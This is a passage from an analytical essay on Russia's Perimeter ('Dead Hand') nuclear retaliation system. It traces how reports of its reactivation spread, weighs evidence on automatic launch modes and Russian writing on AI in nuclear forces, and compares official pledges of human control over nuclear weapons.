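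Danwatch's word "reactivated" is harder to defend. Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, replies that Russia could not reactivate a system it had never deactivated. He relies on a poster, found by the Dossier Center, on the history of military unit 20003, which operates the bunker. The poster dates the first proposals to 1975–1980 and the start of construction to 1982, and describes work continuing to the present day. Podvig concludes from the full chronology that the bunker had been operating for some time before the upgrade. He adds that it is only one of many reserve command posts, and Perimeter only one of many channels for a launch order. Podvig criticises the coverage even though, as he discloses, the Dossier Center quoted him.

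Articles by retired Russian officers suggest how the misunderstanding arose. The Insider covers the dispute in *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026), and its Russian text describes the articles. In 2022 Viktor Khalin, a retired major general, wrote that Perimeter's automation system at Object 1335 was being put on trial combat duty. In 2025 a Colonel Andreev wrote that the facility had gone on full combat duty in 2023, after years of trials. TSN's *“Мертвая рука” Путина*, another Ukrainian account, traces this equipment to a secret decree of 2005 and says that it had passed its tests by 2010.

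The officers were therefore describing a new component that entered service in 2023. The wider system was already running in 2011 and 2018, according to Karakaev and Yesin. LB.ua treats the component and the system as the same thing when it writes that the military returned Perimeter to combat readiness.

According to LB.ua, Khalin said that the upgrade extends beyond the bunker and has given Perimeter mobile command posts and communication links through space. Khodorkovsky (2026), in *Could a machine give Russia’s nuclear launch order?*, reports that it also includes new command rockets. The Soviet Union followed its silo-based command rocket with two mobile ones, Gorn and Sirena. A successor called Sirena-M, based on the modern Yars missile, was planned for delivery by 2025, but the plan does not show that the missile forces have received it. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of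 Putin, founded the Dossier Center, so his article is not an independent check on the center's findings.

### How one source becomes many

Two translations of a remark from Karakaev's interview differ. Nosovsky (2017), writing for the website Pravda.Ru, quoted him as saying that the command for an attack "may come from the system, not people". In Adevărul's version, the order reaches the launchers by missile because other links have failed, and Karakaev draws no contrast between machines and people. Adevărul's version is more likely to be right because it names the newspaper, gives more of the remark and matches the way command rockets work.

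Equipo Nizkor, a human rights group, republished Nosovsky's article eight days after it appeared, and another website now carries that copy. All three sites repeat the same sentence from one general, so they count as one source for the claim that a machine gives launch orders, and the general was probably talking about a radio relay.

The coverage of September 2026 spread faster and in more languages. One chain, followed backwards from an article in the Russian state press, runs like this:

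1. On 28 September the history magazine Rodina reported that Russia had modernised Perimeter (Rodina's *РФ модернизировала советский ядерный контур “Периметр”* (2026)). It credited Danwatch.
2. A day earlier the government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Rodina's sister publication, had run almost the same headline, over an article by Marina Yesina: Yesina (2026), *Россия модернизировала систему ответного ядерного удара “Периметр”*. She attributed the conclusion to British and Danish journalists and also credited Danwatch.
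3. Danwatch and its partners had published on 26 September. They had procurement documents and satellite images for the building work, but for what the new equipment does they leaned on Russian military publications.
4. Those publications included the articles by Khalin and Andreev. Khalin, who wrote the boldest of them, had himself led the work on the new component.

Rossiyskaya Gazeta was repeating a Danish report that relied partly on a Russian general's article about his own project. The Russian newspaper's headline, read alone, could be mistaken for official confirmation. The two experts Yesina quotes, Jeffrey Lewis and a lecturer at a Norwegian military academy, were interpreting the construction, and neither claimed to have seen inside it.

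Other outlets went further than Danwatch. The Turkish newspaper Yeni Akit ran the story under a headline saying that Putin had pressed the button for the Dead Hand (*Rusya’nın “kıyamet sistemi” yeniden devrede! Putin ‘ÖLÜ EL’ için düğmeye bastı*). Telegraf's *“Мертва рука” повертається* describes command rockets sending orders to the surviving launchers and concludes that this rules out the human factor. The article confuses the rockets' automatic broadcast with the decision to launch the rockets.

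Claims that Perimeter now uses artificial intelligence, like the unconfirmed report that Ryabikhin passed on, are weaker still, because no one can examine where they came from. Khalin, the best-placed recent witness, writes of automated and automatic modes, which engineers could build with fixed rules. The procurement documents show that in 2019 the military bought about five megawatts of refrigeration capacity for Object 1335. According to LB.ua, the reporters suggested that it might carry heat away from communications, computing and electrical equipment. Any large command post needs such equipment, so the purchase is not evidence that Perimeter uses AI.

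### Medvedev's "Dead Hand" and Trump's submarines

The most widely reported recent mention of the system came in a quarrel on social media. In July 2025 President Donald Trump demanded that Russia end its war in Ukraine within ten days. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, called this an "ultimatum game" and said each new ultimatum was a step towards war. According to Meduza (2025), Trump called him a "failed former President" and told him to watch his words.

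Medvedev replied on Telegram on 31 July, advising Trump to remember his favourite films about "the walking dead" and how dangerous the Dead Hand could be. The adjective he used for the Dead Hand is translated as "which doesn't even exist" in the version NDTV carried and as "fabled" in The Wire. Either way, he used the name in a joke about zombies and did not say how the system works.

The next day Trump announced in a post that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words (IntelliNews, *Trump orders nuclear submarine deployment amid escalating dispute with Russia's Medvedev*). He did not say whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered, or where they would go (The Moscow Times, 2025). The United States always has nuclear-armed submarines on patrol, so outsiders could not tell whether the order had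 changed anything.

Shelton (2025) reported in *Russia warns against 'nuclear rhetoric' amid Trump row* that the Kremlin played the matter down on 4 August. Its spokesman urged caution about nuclear rhetoric and said Putin's position was definitive.

Specialists treated the exchange as signalling, meaning words or movements intended to influence an opponent. CSIS's *What Trump’s Submarine Threat and Russia’s INF Exit Really Mean* describes social media as again the preferred platform for it. In *US nuclear signalling towards Russia*, Lavikainen (2025) thought Trump's reply was useful for deterring Russian nuclear coercion, although it was unclear what the order involved. Medvedev's critics, however, see his posts as an attempt to stay politically relevant, according to a profile of him on Space War.

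Medvedev's post is poor evidence that Perimeter is still in service, although he may well know how the system works, since he was president from 2008 to 2012 and would have held one of the three nuclear briefcases. The post contains no checkable detail, and it would have served his purpose equally well if the system had been scrapped years before. Journalists supplied the technical description, calling the Dead Hand "automated" (Meduza) or "semi-automated" (The Wire). By September 2026, LB.ua was mentioning the post directly after Karakaev's interview, in a passage about Russia's official acknowledgement of the system.

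### Whether it is switched on in peacetime

Karakaev's phrase "combat duty" means that crews and equipment are standing by, as they are every day for Russia's ordinary missiles. It does not mean that Perimeter has been activated. According to Podvig, activation depends on the preliminary command, which the leaders would normally issue only after the early-warning system had detected a missile attack.

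According to The Insider's summary of Podvig's work, the supreme commander must also approve in advance any retaliation launched without him. With that approval, and once the other conditions were met, a reserve command post could use its own authorisation codes.

The 2026 investigation does not contradict this. According to TSN, the reporters did not claim that the system is permanently in a mode that could start a nuclear war by itself. Khodorkovsky, one of the more alarmed writers on the subject, also says that the leadership would first have to select the automatic mode.

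Claims that Perimeter is permanently activated cannot be traced to a named source. Gazzetta's *Το «Νεκρό Χέρι» της Ρωσίας*, a Greek article of March 2026, describes the system as still active and manned, citing unnamed former officials. But the first launch condition it lists is confirmation that the Kremlin has activated Perimeter, a check that would be unnecessary if the system were always on. The writer may have meant only that crews are on duty.

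Perimeter is therefore most likely staffed but not activated in peacetime. However, Podvig bases his account of current practice largely on Soviet practice, and Russia's leaders could activate the system in a crisis without telling anyone.

### Whether a person must still act

Khalin's statements are the main reason to reopen a question that the Soviet evidence had nearly settled. He helped develop the original Perimeter and returned in the mid-2000s to lead work on its new control component. In the military newspaper Veteran Missileman, he wrote that Russia could now retaliate "both in automated and in automatic mode". Russian engineers distinguish these two words more sharply than everyday English does. In automated mode, the machine performs many of the steps but a person makes the decision. In automatic mode, according to Khodorkovsky, the sequence runs without a fresh human decision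 once the leaders have switched the system on and the programmed conditions are met. In 2026 Khalin again wrote of a "technical possibility" of automatic retaliation.

His access was excellent, and he wrote under his own name. But he was praising equipment whose development he had led, for readers who had served in the same force, and an automatic mode makes the work sound more impressive. He also described what the equipment can do, which doesn't establish that the leaders intend to use it that way or that the crews' instructions allow it.

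Podvig accepts the claim but writes that the automatic capability "existed back in the 1980s as well". This is hard to reconcile with Surikov's testimony that the automatic trigger never entered service. The Insider also quotes an older remark by Podvig that Perimeter had never had an automatic response and still did not. In the older remark he may have meant only the command rockets and their radios, and in the newer one the whole procedure at the reserve command posts.

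The significance of the upgrade depends on whether Soviet engineers installed an automatic mode that their leaders kept switched off, or only designed one. In the first case, Khalin's team replaced old equipment with new. In the second, Russia has since acquired something that the Soviet military leadership refused. The Insider describes one design in which the command rockets would have launched unless a stop order arrived within a set time. The designers abandoned it because they feared that nobody would be able to stop the process.

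Podvig also doubts that, if the rule is to launch when certain conditions are met, it makes much difference whether an officer in the bunker turns the key on seeing a red light or a circuit turns it automatically. It probably doesn't if the officer has strict instructions and no other information. But an officer can become suspicious, as most crews did when they received a false order in the mid-1970s. An automatic mode would remove this safeguard, which has worked at least once but might not work in a bunker cut off from the world.

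He is more worried about the earlier stage, when the leaders use a partly automated assessment of the warning data to decide whether to issue the preliminary command. If they issued it simply because of what they saw on a screen, an officer in the Urals would still have to turn a key, but would be acting on a decision largely shaped by machines.

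## What Russian officers and scholars write about AI in the nuclear forces

Some Russian specialists share Podvig's worry about the warning stage. Dmitry Stefanovich, a researcher at the Institute of World Economy and International Relations in Moscow, warned that even if officers still assess, decide and fire, they might base their whole view of a situation on a machine's conclusions. His article for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, is undated, but its newest reference is from 2018.

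The broadest guide to Russian writing on AI in the nuclear forces is Oleg Shakirov's bibliography *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, published by the European Leadership Network in 2023. According to the network, Shakirov previously worked at several Moscow policy institutes. He drew mainly on Russian military journals for maintenance, early warning and command, and on international relations journals for strategic stability and arms control.

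Many of the named examples below come second-hand from Knowt's study notes of the same title, an unofficial digest of the bibliography, so the wording may have changed, as it probably did in one case. Stefanovich cites an official encyclopaedia of the Strategic Missile Forces that defines military AI as a field of research and lists decision support, missile guidance and expert systems as the relevant areas. In Knowt's version, the missile forces were already using AI for all three by 2009.

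### Guarding and maintaining the missiles

Most of the uses Russian authors propose have little to do with launch decisions. In 2021, Matvienko and Uvarov sorted possible tasks for AI in the Strategic Missile Forces into eight classes. According to Knowt, these include managing communication networks, protecting information, biometric identification, guarding launchers and processing sensor signals about the reliability of weapons. Only one class, decision support for daily and combat management, could bear directly on whether to launch, and that term refers to helping a commander decide.

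The research is often modest. In 2018 three authors presented a neural network for predicting how much working life the parts of a missile system have left, and tested it on air-conditioning equipment. Stefanovich nevertheless thinks such forecasts would suit a force that keeps extending the life of old missiles. According to Knowt, an automated supply system proposed in 2015 for mobile missile units was expected to make information processing 2.8 times faster on average, decision-making 1.3 times faster, and orders twice as likely to get through under nuclear attack or jamming. These figures come from a mathematical model by the people who proposed the system, and the orders presumably concern supplies.

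Automation has gone furthest in guarding the bases. Karakaev, the missile forces' commander, has described the Typhoon-M, a vehicle that uses radar and optical sensors to find saboteurs. The missile division at Kozelsk has remote-controlled guns. At the launch sites of Yars and Avangard missiles, a system called Dym-2 can work either under human control or autonomously, though it is unclear whether it can open fire in autonomous mode. Researchers are still trying to train neural networks to tell friend from foe, which suggests that the guns cannot yet do so reliably. Even an autonomous gun guarding a silo would not be evidence that a machine controls the missile inside.

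### Early warning and missile defence

Lieutenant Colonel Andrey Zhuravlev argues that people can no longer process the volume of modern radar imagery and that neural networks should do it. Stefanovich sees a larger role for AI, which he says could help establish the scale and source of an attack and the attacker's possible intentions, and then quickly develop a response. Sensors can measure scale and source but not intentions. A machine that estimated intentions and drafted a response would go beyond filtering warning data to recommending what to do about it.

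Yury Anoshko, who heads the radar company Radio Technical and Information Systems, would give AI a much smaller role. According to Knowt, he would let it do calculations and diagnose faults in the radar stations, but he insists that people must make any decision based on warning data, because a software error could have irreversible consequences. He cited the film *Terminator* as a warning.

Sergey Suchkov, head of the Main Centre for Missile Attack Warning, gave the most specific example. In March 2022 his centre detected a launch, North Korean according to Knowt. The equipment worked automatically, and staff then analysed the missile's flight and confirmed that the launch was real. *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* says the personnel made "the final decision on the validity of the launch".

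Suchkov ran the centre and described a particular event, so his remark deserves more weight than a general assurance. But North Korea was testing missiles at the time, and a single missile from there did not require Russia to respond within minutes, so the staff had time to finish their analysis. They might not have that time in a large attack. On Ryabikhin's and Podvig's accounts, the alarm could go up the chain of command before the staff reached a judgement, as it did in 1983. Suchkov's example therefore shows that people take part in warning, but leaves open whether they would reach a judgement in time.

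Missile defence allows even less time. A new Soviet institute at Zelenograd, outside Moscow, began studying neural networks for missile defence as early as 1962. Today the Don-2N radar near Moscow can track more than 100 complex ballistic targets automatically, but operators must still "press the button" to launch interceptors, according to Knowt. By then the computer has found and tracked the targets. An operator cannot check a hundred tracks in the time available, so in practice the button mostly lets him hold fire.

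Western analysts have generally assumed that the interceptors defending Moscow carry nuclear warheads. If they do, the button launches nuclear weapons, although only defensively and near Russia's capital. The need for speed gives the Russian military a stronger reason to remove the human operator here than anywhere else in the nuclear forces. If the operator still has to act, that suggests some caution, but outsiders have only the description as evidence.

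### Command of the nuclear forces

Russian officers and scholars who have published on the subject nearly all agree that AI should not replace people in nuclear command. Igor Fazletdinov, a military scholar, says no level of AI should exclude people from the control loop of nuclear weapon systems, and Knowt presents this as a strong consensus among his colleagues. The rule would forbid a launch with no human act, but it would not forbid a launch by officers with pre-delegated authority.

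Karakaev made a similar distinction, saying that the system for delivering combat orders is automated, not automatic. He also rejected the idea that better AI would lead the missile forces to give up duty shifts. This makes it even less likely that he meant to tell Komsomolskaya Pravda in 2011 that a machine gives launch orders.

Karakaev's distinction seems to conflict with Khalin's claim that Perimeter now has both an automated and an automatic mode. The two officers may have been talking about different equipment, Karakaev about the everyday command network and Khalin about the reserve system. Or Karakaev may have been describing how the forces operate, and Khalin what the new component could do. Karakaev had more authority to speak about current practice.

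Stefanovich expects that once the forces turn to retaliation, AI will help commanders plan how to move launchers out of the way of an attack and optimise the retaliatory strike. He treats a Perimeter that issues and executes orders by itself as a theoretical possibility and says that a human always remains part of the chain. But he adds that full automation is technologically feasible, and that giving machines launch authority in advance "may well return to the agenda" if strategic stability deteriorates rapidly. *The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (2023) defines strategic stability as the absence of incentives for armed conflict between nuclear powers.

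This forecast comes from a civilian scholar who cites no plan or official. The word "return" fits the Soviet documents, which show that officials had discussed an automatic mode. Relations between Russia and the West have since become much worse, but work on Khalin's new component began in the mid-2000s, so the war in Ukraine cannot have prompted it.

Defence ministry researchers have not settled whether military AI would make nuclear war less likely. According to Knowt's summary, Protasov and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In one, AI produces a "universal" deterrence and complete stability. In the other, one side wrongly believes that AI has given it assured superiority, and the risk of unintended escalation grows.

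### The automated command system

Russian officers wanted to automate command long before neural networks became popular. They want an "automated command and control system for forces and weapons", a digital network that would link sensors, commanders and weapons to shorten the time between finding a target and hitting it. Kateryna Bondar examined the project in CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, using military journals, official statements and more than 150 Telegram channels and groups where engineers and volunteers discuss their work.

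In the early 2000s the defence ministry started by writing standards for terminology, system design and communications. In 2013 it adopted a Russian operating system, Astra Linux, for its automated command systems. Yet Bondar found no fully deployed, end-to-end system at the tactical level, and front-line units still relied on commercial apps and volunteer-written software. An earlier tactical system had moved into production by 2018, but its data links were unreliable and it performed badly under jamming. In August 2025 the defence minister announced another tactical system, called Svod. Bondar could not tell whether it was a new design or a reworked version of the old projects.

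She blames organisation more than technology. The ministry depends on Soviet-era research institutes that are good at missiles and other familiar hardware but slow to develop software. Before a project starts, officials collect its requirements largely on paper questionnaires. Several organisations hold parts of the necessary data, and none is clearly responsible for all of it.

Much recent writing in military journals concerns these practical problems. In 2025 A. A. Protasov and colleagues published an article in Military Thought on standards for automated command systems. Early the same year, according to Bondar, other military scholars admitted that Russia still had no full-scale system for managing its drones and was roughly one and a half to two years behind Ukraine. Their admission is unusually credible because they had no obvious reason to make their own army look slow, though they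 may have wanted a larger budget.

In the official design, AI is an "intelligent component" that forecasts the course of a battle, including how far and how fast an army will advance and what losses it will suffer. It then proposes courses of action, and the commander chooses one. Russian specialists rate their image and signal processing at 6 to 9 on the nine-point technology readiness scale, where 9 means proven in use. They rate text processing at only 1 to 3, which is early research. The low rating for text matters for headquarters because commanders spend more than 55 per cent of their time on documents when they plan and carry out missions.

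Bondar does not discuss nuclear forces, and Russia's failure to connect a whole army does not show that it would struggle to automate a launch. A conventional command system has to handle thousands of moving units and constantly changing data, while a launch-order network sends short, fixed messages to a known set of launchers. Soviet engineers had automated much of that by the 1980s, and such a network also resembles the kind of hardware project that the old institutes do well.

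Enthusiasm for AI in drones also does not show a willingness to use it for nuclear decisions. According to a Russian colonel whom Bondar cites, drone units strike roughly 300 targets a day. Developers get a steady supply of training data from the footage and can correct an error the following week. Nuclear command has almost no comparable data, and a single error could be catastrophic.

If Russian text-processing tools were still at the research stage in 2025, the military was probably not then using AI to read reports from across the government and advise the president in a nuclear crisis. That may soon change. Bondar expects Russian developers to catch up by adapting open-weight language models, which anyone can download and modify.

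### Poseidon, Burevestnik and AI aboard a weapon

Stefanovich considers it extremely important to distinguish between AI that helps commanders make and carry out decisions and onboard AI that guides a weapon. His clearest example of the second kind is Avangard, a glider that a missile releases at hypersonic speed. Guiding the glider from outside during flight is extremely difficult, so it needs its own intelligent guidance. He also mentions smart decoys and random course changes to get past missile defences.

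Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered underwater vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead, belongs mainly to this second group. Vladimir Putin presented it in 2018. Radio waves hardly penetrate deep water, so a submerged vehicle must steer and avoid obstacles largely by itself. Public evidence does not show whether Poseidon does this with learning software or with fixed rules. Stefanovich thinks AI would be useful aboard such vehicles, but also very dangerous if the vehicles went out of control or ran into an adversary's drones.

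Burevestnik is a nuclear-powered cruise missile that can carry a nuclear warhead. Little is public about its guidance. Cruise missiles have followed programmed routes for decades, and a much longer flight requires better navigation but not necessarily a new kind of automated decision.

Normally, a person orders the launch of either weapon and the machine carries out the order. An intercontinental ballistic missile is also beyond human control once it has left its silo, but nobody regards that as delegating the launch decision to its guidance computer. Autonomy after launch affects whether the weapon arrives, and perhaps what it hits, but not who chooses to use it.

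The ability to recall a weapon after launch matters much more for Poseidon than for a ballistic missile. A ballistic missile's flight lasts no more than about half an hour, while Poseidon would take 50 hours to travel 5,000 kilometres, even at 100 kilometres an hour. In that time the leaders might agree to a ceasefire, or discover that they had launched because of a false alarm. If they could not reach the vehicle, it would still carry out an order they no longer wanted.

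Delegation would become an issue if Russia sent an armed Poseidon to sea in a crisis and kept it waiting there. People would still be making the decision if the vehicle attacked only after receiving a coded order. If it were programmed to attack after losing contact with Moscow, it would be an underwater version of Dead Hand. There is no public evidence that Russia plans to use it this way.

| Use of AI | Before or after the launch decision | Effect on that decision |
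| --- | --- | --- |
| Assessing a missile warning | Before | Shapes what the leaders know |
| Planning a retaliatory strike | Before | Shapes the options they see |
| Steering an Avangard glider | After | None |
| Steering Poseidon or Burevestnik to a target | After | None |
| Deciding whether a waiting Poseidon attacks (hypothetical) | The machine's choice is the decision | The machine makes it |

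The software in the first two rows of the table bears more directly on delegation than the weapons in the lower half, though the weapons attract more attention. Stefanovich writes that a state sees a potential adversary's new capability both as a threat and as something to copy. Software in a command post is much easier to hide than an onboard guidance system, which is at least visible as part of a weapon, so neither side could easily tell how much the other had automated.

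### What Perimeter's survival implies

Samuel Bendett, who analyses Russian military technology at the American research organisation CNA, has tried to infer Russian preferences from Perimeter. In a passage that Fox News quotes from CNAS's *The Role of AI in Russia's Confrontation with the West* (2024), he writes that the system's continued existence "implies the preference for semiautomatic, instead of fully automated, systems". Like Yarynich, he thinks Perimeter makes a mistaken launch less likely by taking pressure off the leaders.

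Good evidence supports Bendett's premise that Perimeter still exists, and most detailed accounts agree with him that it is semi-automatic. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) likewise says that launch authority passes to duty officers, after the system has waited between about 15 minutes and an hour for an order to halt.

Perimeter's survival is weak evidence of what kind of system Russia prefers. A state may keep an old system because it is cheap to maintain, because nobody wants to take responsibility for abolishing it, or because it frightens the enemy. To learn what Russia prefers, one would need to see it choose between a semi-automatic system and a fully automatic one. Keeping Perimeter did not require that choice, so Russia might have kept it whichever type its leaders preferred.

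By contrast, New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* cites Perimeter as a historical counterexample to the idea that leaders would never hand such authority to a computer, though it still describes fully autonomous nuclear weapons as unlikely. Since observers can cite Perimeter as a sign of either restraint or willingness, its survival is weak evidence for both.

The Soviet leadership's rejection of the automatic trigger supports Bendett's conclusion better than his own argument does, because the leaders were actually choosing between an automatic trigger and a human one. But that decision is about forty years old, and Khalin's account of the new component is the main evidence against assuming that the same preference holds today. If Khalin is right, Russia now has both options, whether his team added the automatic mode or inherited it, and Perimeter's survival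 does not show which one Russia's leaders prefer.

Secondary reports also make Bendett's position sound more definite than it is. According to Fox News, he argues that integrating AI with nuclear command is at the top of Russia's list. The CNAS summary of his report says only that Russia is "likely" to apply AI in the command, control, management and use of its nuclear forces. Bendett himself told Fox News that the nuclear forces will be part of a larger effort to use such technology alongside the analysis of human operators.

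### What these authors can know and say

Secrecy limits what Russian officers and scholars publish on this subject. In *Russian military debates AI development and use* (2023), Bendett notes that Russian military academics publish little about generative AI or rapid advances in training neural networks, although the military follows both closely. He suspects that fuller discussions continue in classified settings. According to CNAS, less open material has been available since the invasion of Ukraine. Still, CNA's *AI and Autonomy in Russia* (2022) translates several articles on war and AI that Russian military authors wrote after the invasion began.

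Serving officers need permission to discuss nuclear command, so someone has presumably reviewed any article they publish. Authors may write that people must stay in control because they believe it or because they were told to say so. An officer who favoured automatic retaliation might be unable to publish his view. The near-unanimity among authors is therefore weaker evidence than it would be in a country where they could disagree freely. Secret work would not appear in the journals, so the absence of articles about machines making launch decisions shows little about whether anyone is working on such machines.

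The authors also differ in how much they have seen first-hand. Suchkov and Karakaev commanded the organisations they described. Anoshko's company supplies equipment to the warning system. Stefanovich works at a civilian institute, and the academics who modelled supply chains and air conditioners may never have entered a launch control post. The commanders are better sources on what the forces do today, but they are also the least free to talk. Stefanovich could speculate about machines with launch authority partly because he had no responsibility for missiles.

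Many of these writers have a financial reason to exaggerate what AI can do. Vasily Burenok, who calls AI a main direction of scientific progress, heads the 46th Central Research Institute, which the defence ministry made its leading organisation for military AI in 2021. Others describe an arms race between the United States and China and urge Russia to take "mirror measures", which would need funding. Such writers lose nothing by giving assurances about human control, and a director who wants funds for radar software will find it easier to get them if he promises that the software won't start a war.

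Russian officials and experts agree less about the distant future than about the present. Bendett found that defence ministry officials insist the final decision belongs to the human commander, while some Russian experts expect robotic systems eventually to make decisions in combat. Those experts were writing about warfare in general, so applying their prediction to nuclear launches would be the same mistake as inferring nuclear policy from drones.

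Of Shakirov's two groups, the military writers tend to treat AI as a technical problem, such as how to process a radar image faster, while the international relations scholars treat it as a diplomatic one. Few people in either group ask how a faster radar image would change what a president believes eight minutes before impact. They also lack a common vocabulary for discussing the question. The European Leadership Network recommends that governments draw up a shared glossary of AI terms, because this problem complicates discussion within countries as well as between them.

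## What the Russian government has declared about human control

Russian officers and scholars can recommend that people keep control of nuclear weapons, but only the state can require it. The most authoritative public text is a decree Vladimir Putin signed on 19 November 2024, which approved a new version of the Basic Principles of State Policy on Nuclear Deterrence. Its 26 paragraphs cover when Russia might use nuclear weapons and which bodies are responsible for them. There are two full English translations: *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College, and *Russian President Putin Signs 'Executive Order Approving The Basic Principles'* (2024), by MEMRI, a media-monitoring institute.

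### What the law gives to the president

Under paragraph 20, the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons. TASS (2020), the state news agency, reported the same provision in the previous version, and the Military Doctrine, a broader statement of defence policy, also contains it. The 2024 revision kept the provision but lowered the threshold for a nuclear response to a conventional attack. In the 2020 version, Russia reserved the right to respond with nuclear weapons if such an attack threatened the very existence of the state. Since 2024, a critical threat to its sovereignty or territorial integrity has been enough.

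Putin is also supreme commander of the armed forces, so he issued the text as the person who controls the weapons. Paragraph 7 makes it binding on every organisation involved in nuclear deterrence. Later paragraphs divide the work. The defence ministry, through the General Staff, plans and carries out military measures. The Security Council sets the main lines of military policy and coordinates the agencies. The government handles economic, foreign and information policy. This division helps in judging later declarations, several of which came from diplomats.

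Paragraph 19 lists five conditions under which Russia might use nuclear weapons. Two of them concern warning of attack and permit a nuclear launch before anything has exploded. One is reliable information that ballistic missiles are heading for Russian territory or an ally's. The other is reliable information that an enemy has launched large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or hypersonic weapons and that they have crossed the Russian border.

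The conditions in the Basic Principles determine only the "possibility" of nuclear use. They do not require a launch, and paragraph 20 leaves the decision to the president. A Dead Hand would need a condition that triggers a launch as soon as it is met. The document does not define "reliable" information or a "massive" launch, or name anyone who must certify that the information is reliable. According to Ryabikhin, computers set the threat level, so a president could comply fully with the decree while relying on a machine's finding that one of the conditions had been met. The Basic Principles do not mention artificial intelligence or automation.

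The translations differ on a third condition, which is relevant to command systems. In the Naval War College version, Russia might respond to a "strike" on government or military sites if losing them would undermine its nuclear response. MEMRI's version refers to enemy "actions" against such sites. This is closer to the Russian word, *vozdeystvie*, which can mean anything that affects its target. A cyberattack that cut the General Staff's links to its launchers might count, even without a physical attack.

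### If the president is dead or out of reach

The Basic Principles make no provision for the president dying or losing contact with his forces. Yet paragraph 12 is meant to convince adversaries that retaliation is inevitable, and paragraph 13 calls for forces that can inflict unacceptable damage in any circumstances. Those circumstances would have to include a surprise strike on Moscow that killed the president, the only person entitled to order retaliation. Perimeter was built for that case, but the published policy does not mention the system or explain how it fits with paragraph 20.

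Under Article 92 of the constitution, the prime minister takes over temporarily whenever the president cannot perform his duties. The article denies an acting president some powers, such as dissolving the lower house of parliament, but not nuclear command. According to the usual accounts, though, the prime minister does not hold one of the three nuclear briefcases. An attack on Moscow might also kill him, and the constitution names no further successor.

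The advance approval that Podvig describes would fill the gap better. A Russian lawyer could argue that this approval is the president's decision, and that officers in a reserve command post who later launch are only carrying it out. But if a launch decision has to respond to an attack that has actually happened, the officers make it, and paragraph 20 describes only the normal case. Both readings are consistent with paragraph 16, which requires centralised command over nuclear use. The decree neither authorises pre-delegation nor forbids it, and any rules on the subject are presumably secret.

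### One sentence in the 2026 national report

The parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty review it every few years, and since 2010 they have asked one another for national reports. In March 2026, before a review conference in New York, the Moscow newspaper Kommersant described Russia's report, prepared by the Foreign Ministry. The report restates that the president decides on nuclear use, citing the Military Doctrine and the Basic Principles, and then discusses the human role more generally.

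Russia claims to permanently ensure "the determining involvement and judgement of a human being" (a literal translation of *определяющая вовлеченность и суждение человека*) in the field of nuclear weapons, including through strict control by the country's highest military and political leaders. It describes this approach as a constant amid technological progress. The passage that Kommersant quotes does not mention AI.

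English readers have met the phrase in at least two forms. *Messages from Moscow* (2026), an article in a newsletter on nuclear policy, has "decisive human involvement and judgment". The Arms Control Association, using a machine translation, has human involvement and judgment that "play a decisive role". The differences are small, but they affect how much Russia has claimed:

- **"Determining" or "decisive".** Involvement is determining if it settles the outcome. It does not have to be the last step, and machines can take part as well. A leader who switches on an automatic system in a crisis has arguably settled the outcome.
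- **Involvement and judgement.** In Russian the adjective agrees grammatically with "involvement". It can apply to "judgement" as well, but it need not. The Arms Control Association's version removes this ambiguity by giving both a decisive role.
- **"Control" or "oversight".** The newsletter has "strict control" by the leadership and the Arms Control Association has "strict oversight". The Russian word, *kontrol*, often means checking or supervision. For command over the use of nuclear weapons, the Basic Principles use a different word, *upravlenie*. "Oversight" is probably closer, and a leader can oversee a system without approving each thing it does.
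- **"Overall".** The newsletter's version begins with this word, which is missing from Kommersant's quotation. It may be a simple connective. Read strictly, it would make the claim true of Russia's nuclear arrangements in general while leaving room for an exception.

Kommersant's summary is firmer than the sentence it quotes. The newspaper wrote that people must make all key decisions about nuclear weapons, but the quoted sentence does not mention decisions. It concerns the whole field of nuclear weapons, which presumably includes guarding, moving and maintaining them. One advantage of this breadth is that it also covers the assessment of warnings, the stage that worries Podvig and Stefanovich. But a claim this broad is hard to disprove. Russia could cite the thousands of officers on duty as proof of determining human involvement, even if one reserve system could launch by itself. Only the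 line about the president deals with the launch decision, and it repeats existing law.

A Perimeter crew would probably satisfy the sentence, because human officers would decide whether to launch the command rockets and the leaders would have activated the system beforehand. The reference to leadership control is harder to satisfy, since the crew acts only when the leaders have gone silent, but Russia could reply that approval in advance is a form of control. The automatic mode that Khalin describes fits less well, because nobody would assess the actual attack. Even then, a government lawyer could argue that the leaders exercised judgement when they selected that mode.

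The national report also states that control over Russian nuclear weapons "is not transferred to anyone". According to *Messages from Moscow*, this passage defends the deployment of Russian weapons in Belarus against the charge that it breaks the treaty, which forbids nuclear powers to transfer such weapons to other states. Quoted alone, the line would seem to rule out pre-delegation to Russian officers in a bunker in the Urals, which it was not written to address.

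The Foreign Ministry, which does not operate nuclear weapons, presumably cleared the wording with the military, but the diplomats who drafted it may not have known what standing instructions a reserve command post has. Moscow also did little to draw attention to the sentence. In his address to the conference on 29 April 2026, the head of the Russian delegation, Ambassador Belousov (not the Andrei Belousov who became defence minister in 2024), referred delegates to the national report but did not repeat its assurance (Belousov 2026, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). Putin's message to the conference, which Belousov read out, did not mention it either. Both texts had other subjects, so the omission proves little.

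### How the other nuclear powers worded it

In August 2022 the United States, Britain and France gave the previous review conference a joint paper on the same subject. The Arms Control Association quotes their promise to maintain human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. "Informing" covers the warning stage and "executing" covers the launch. The Russian sentence mentions neither, and "all" is stronger than "determining". The word "critical" leaves a loophole in the Western text, because a government could automate the sorting of radar data and argue that this step was not critical.

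Joe Biden and Xi Jinping used narrower wording in November 2024, when they affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their wording would allow software to handle all of the warning data. But it explicitly covers the decision itself, and as leaders of nuclear powers they had far more say over the weapons than any foreign ministry. They affirmed only that human control is needed and did not describe what either country actually does.

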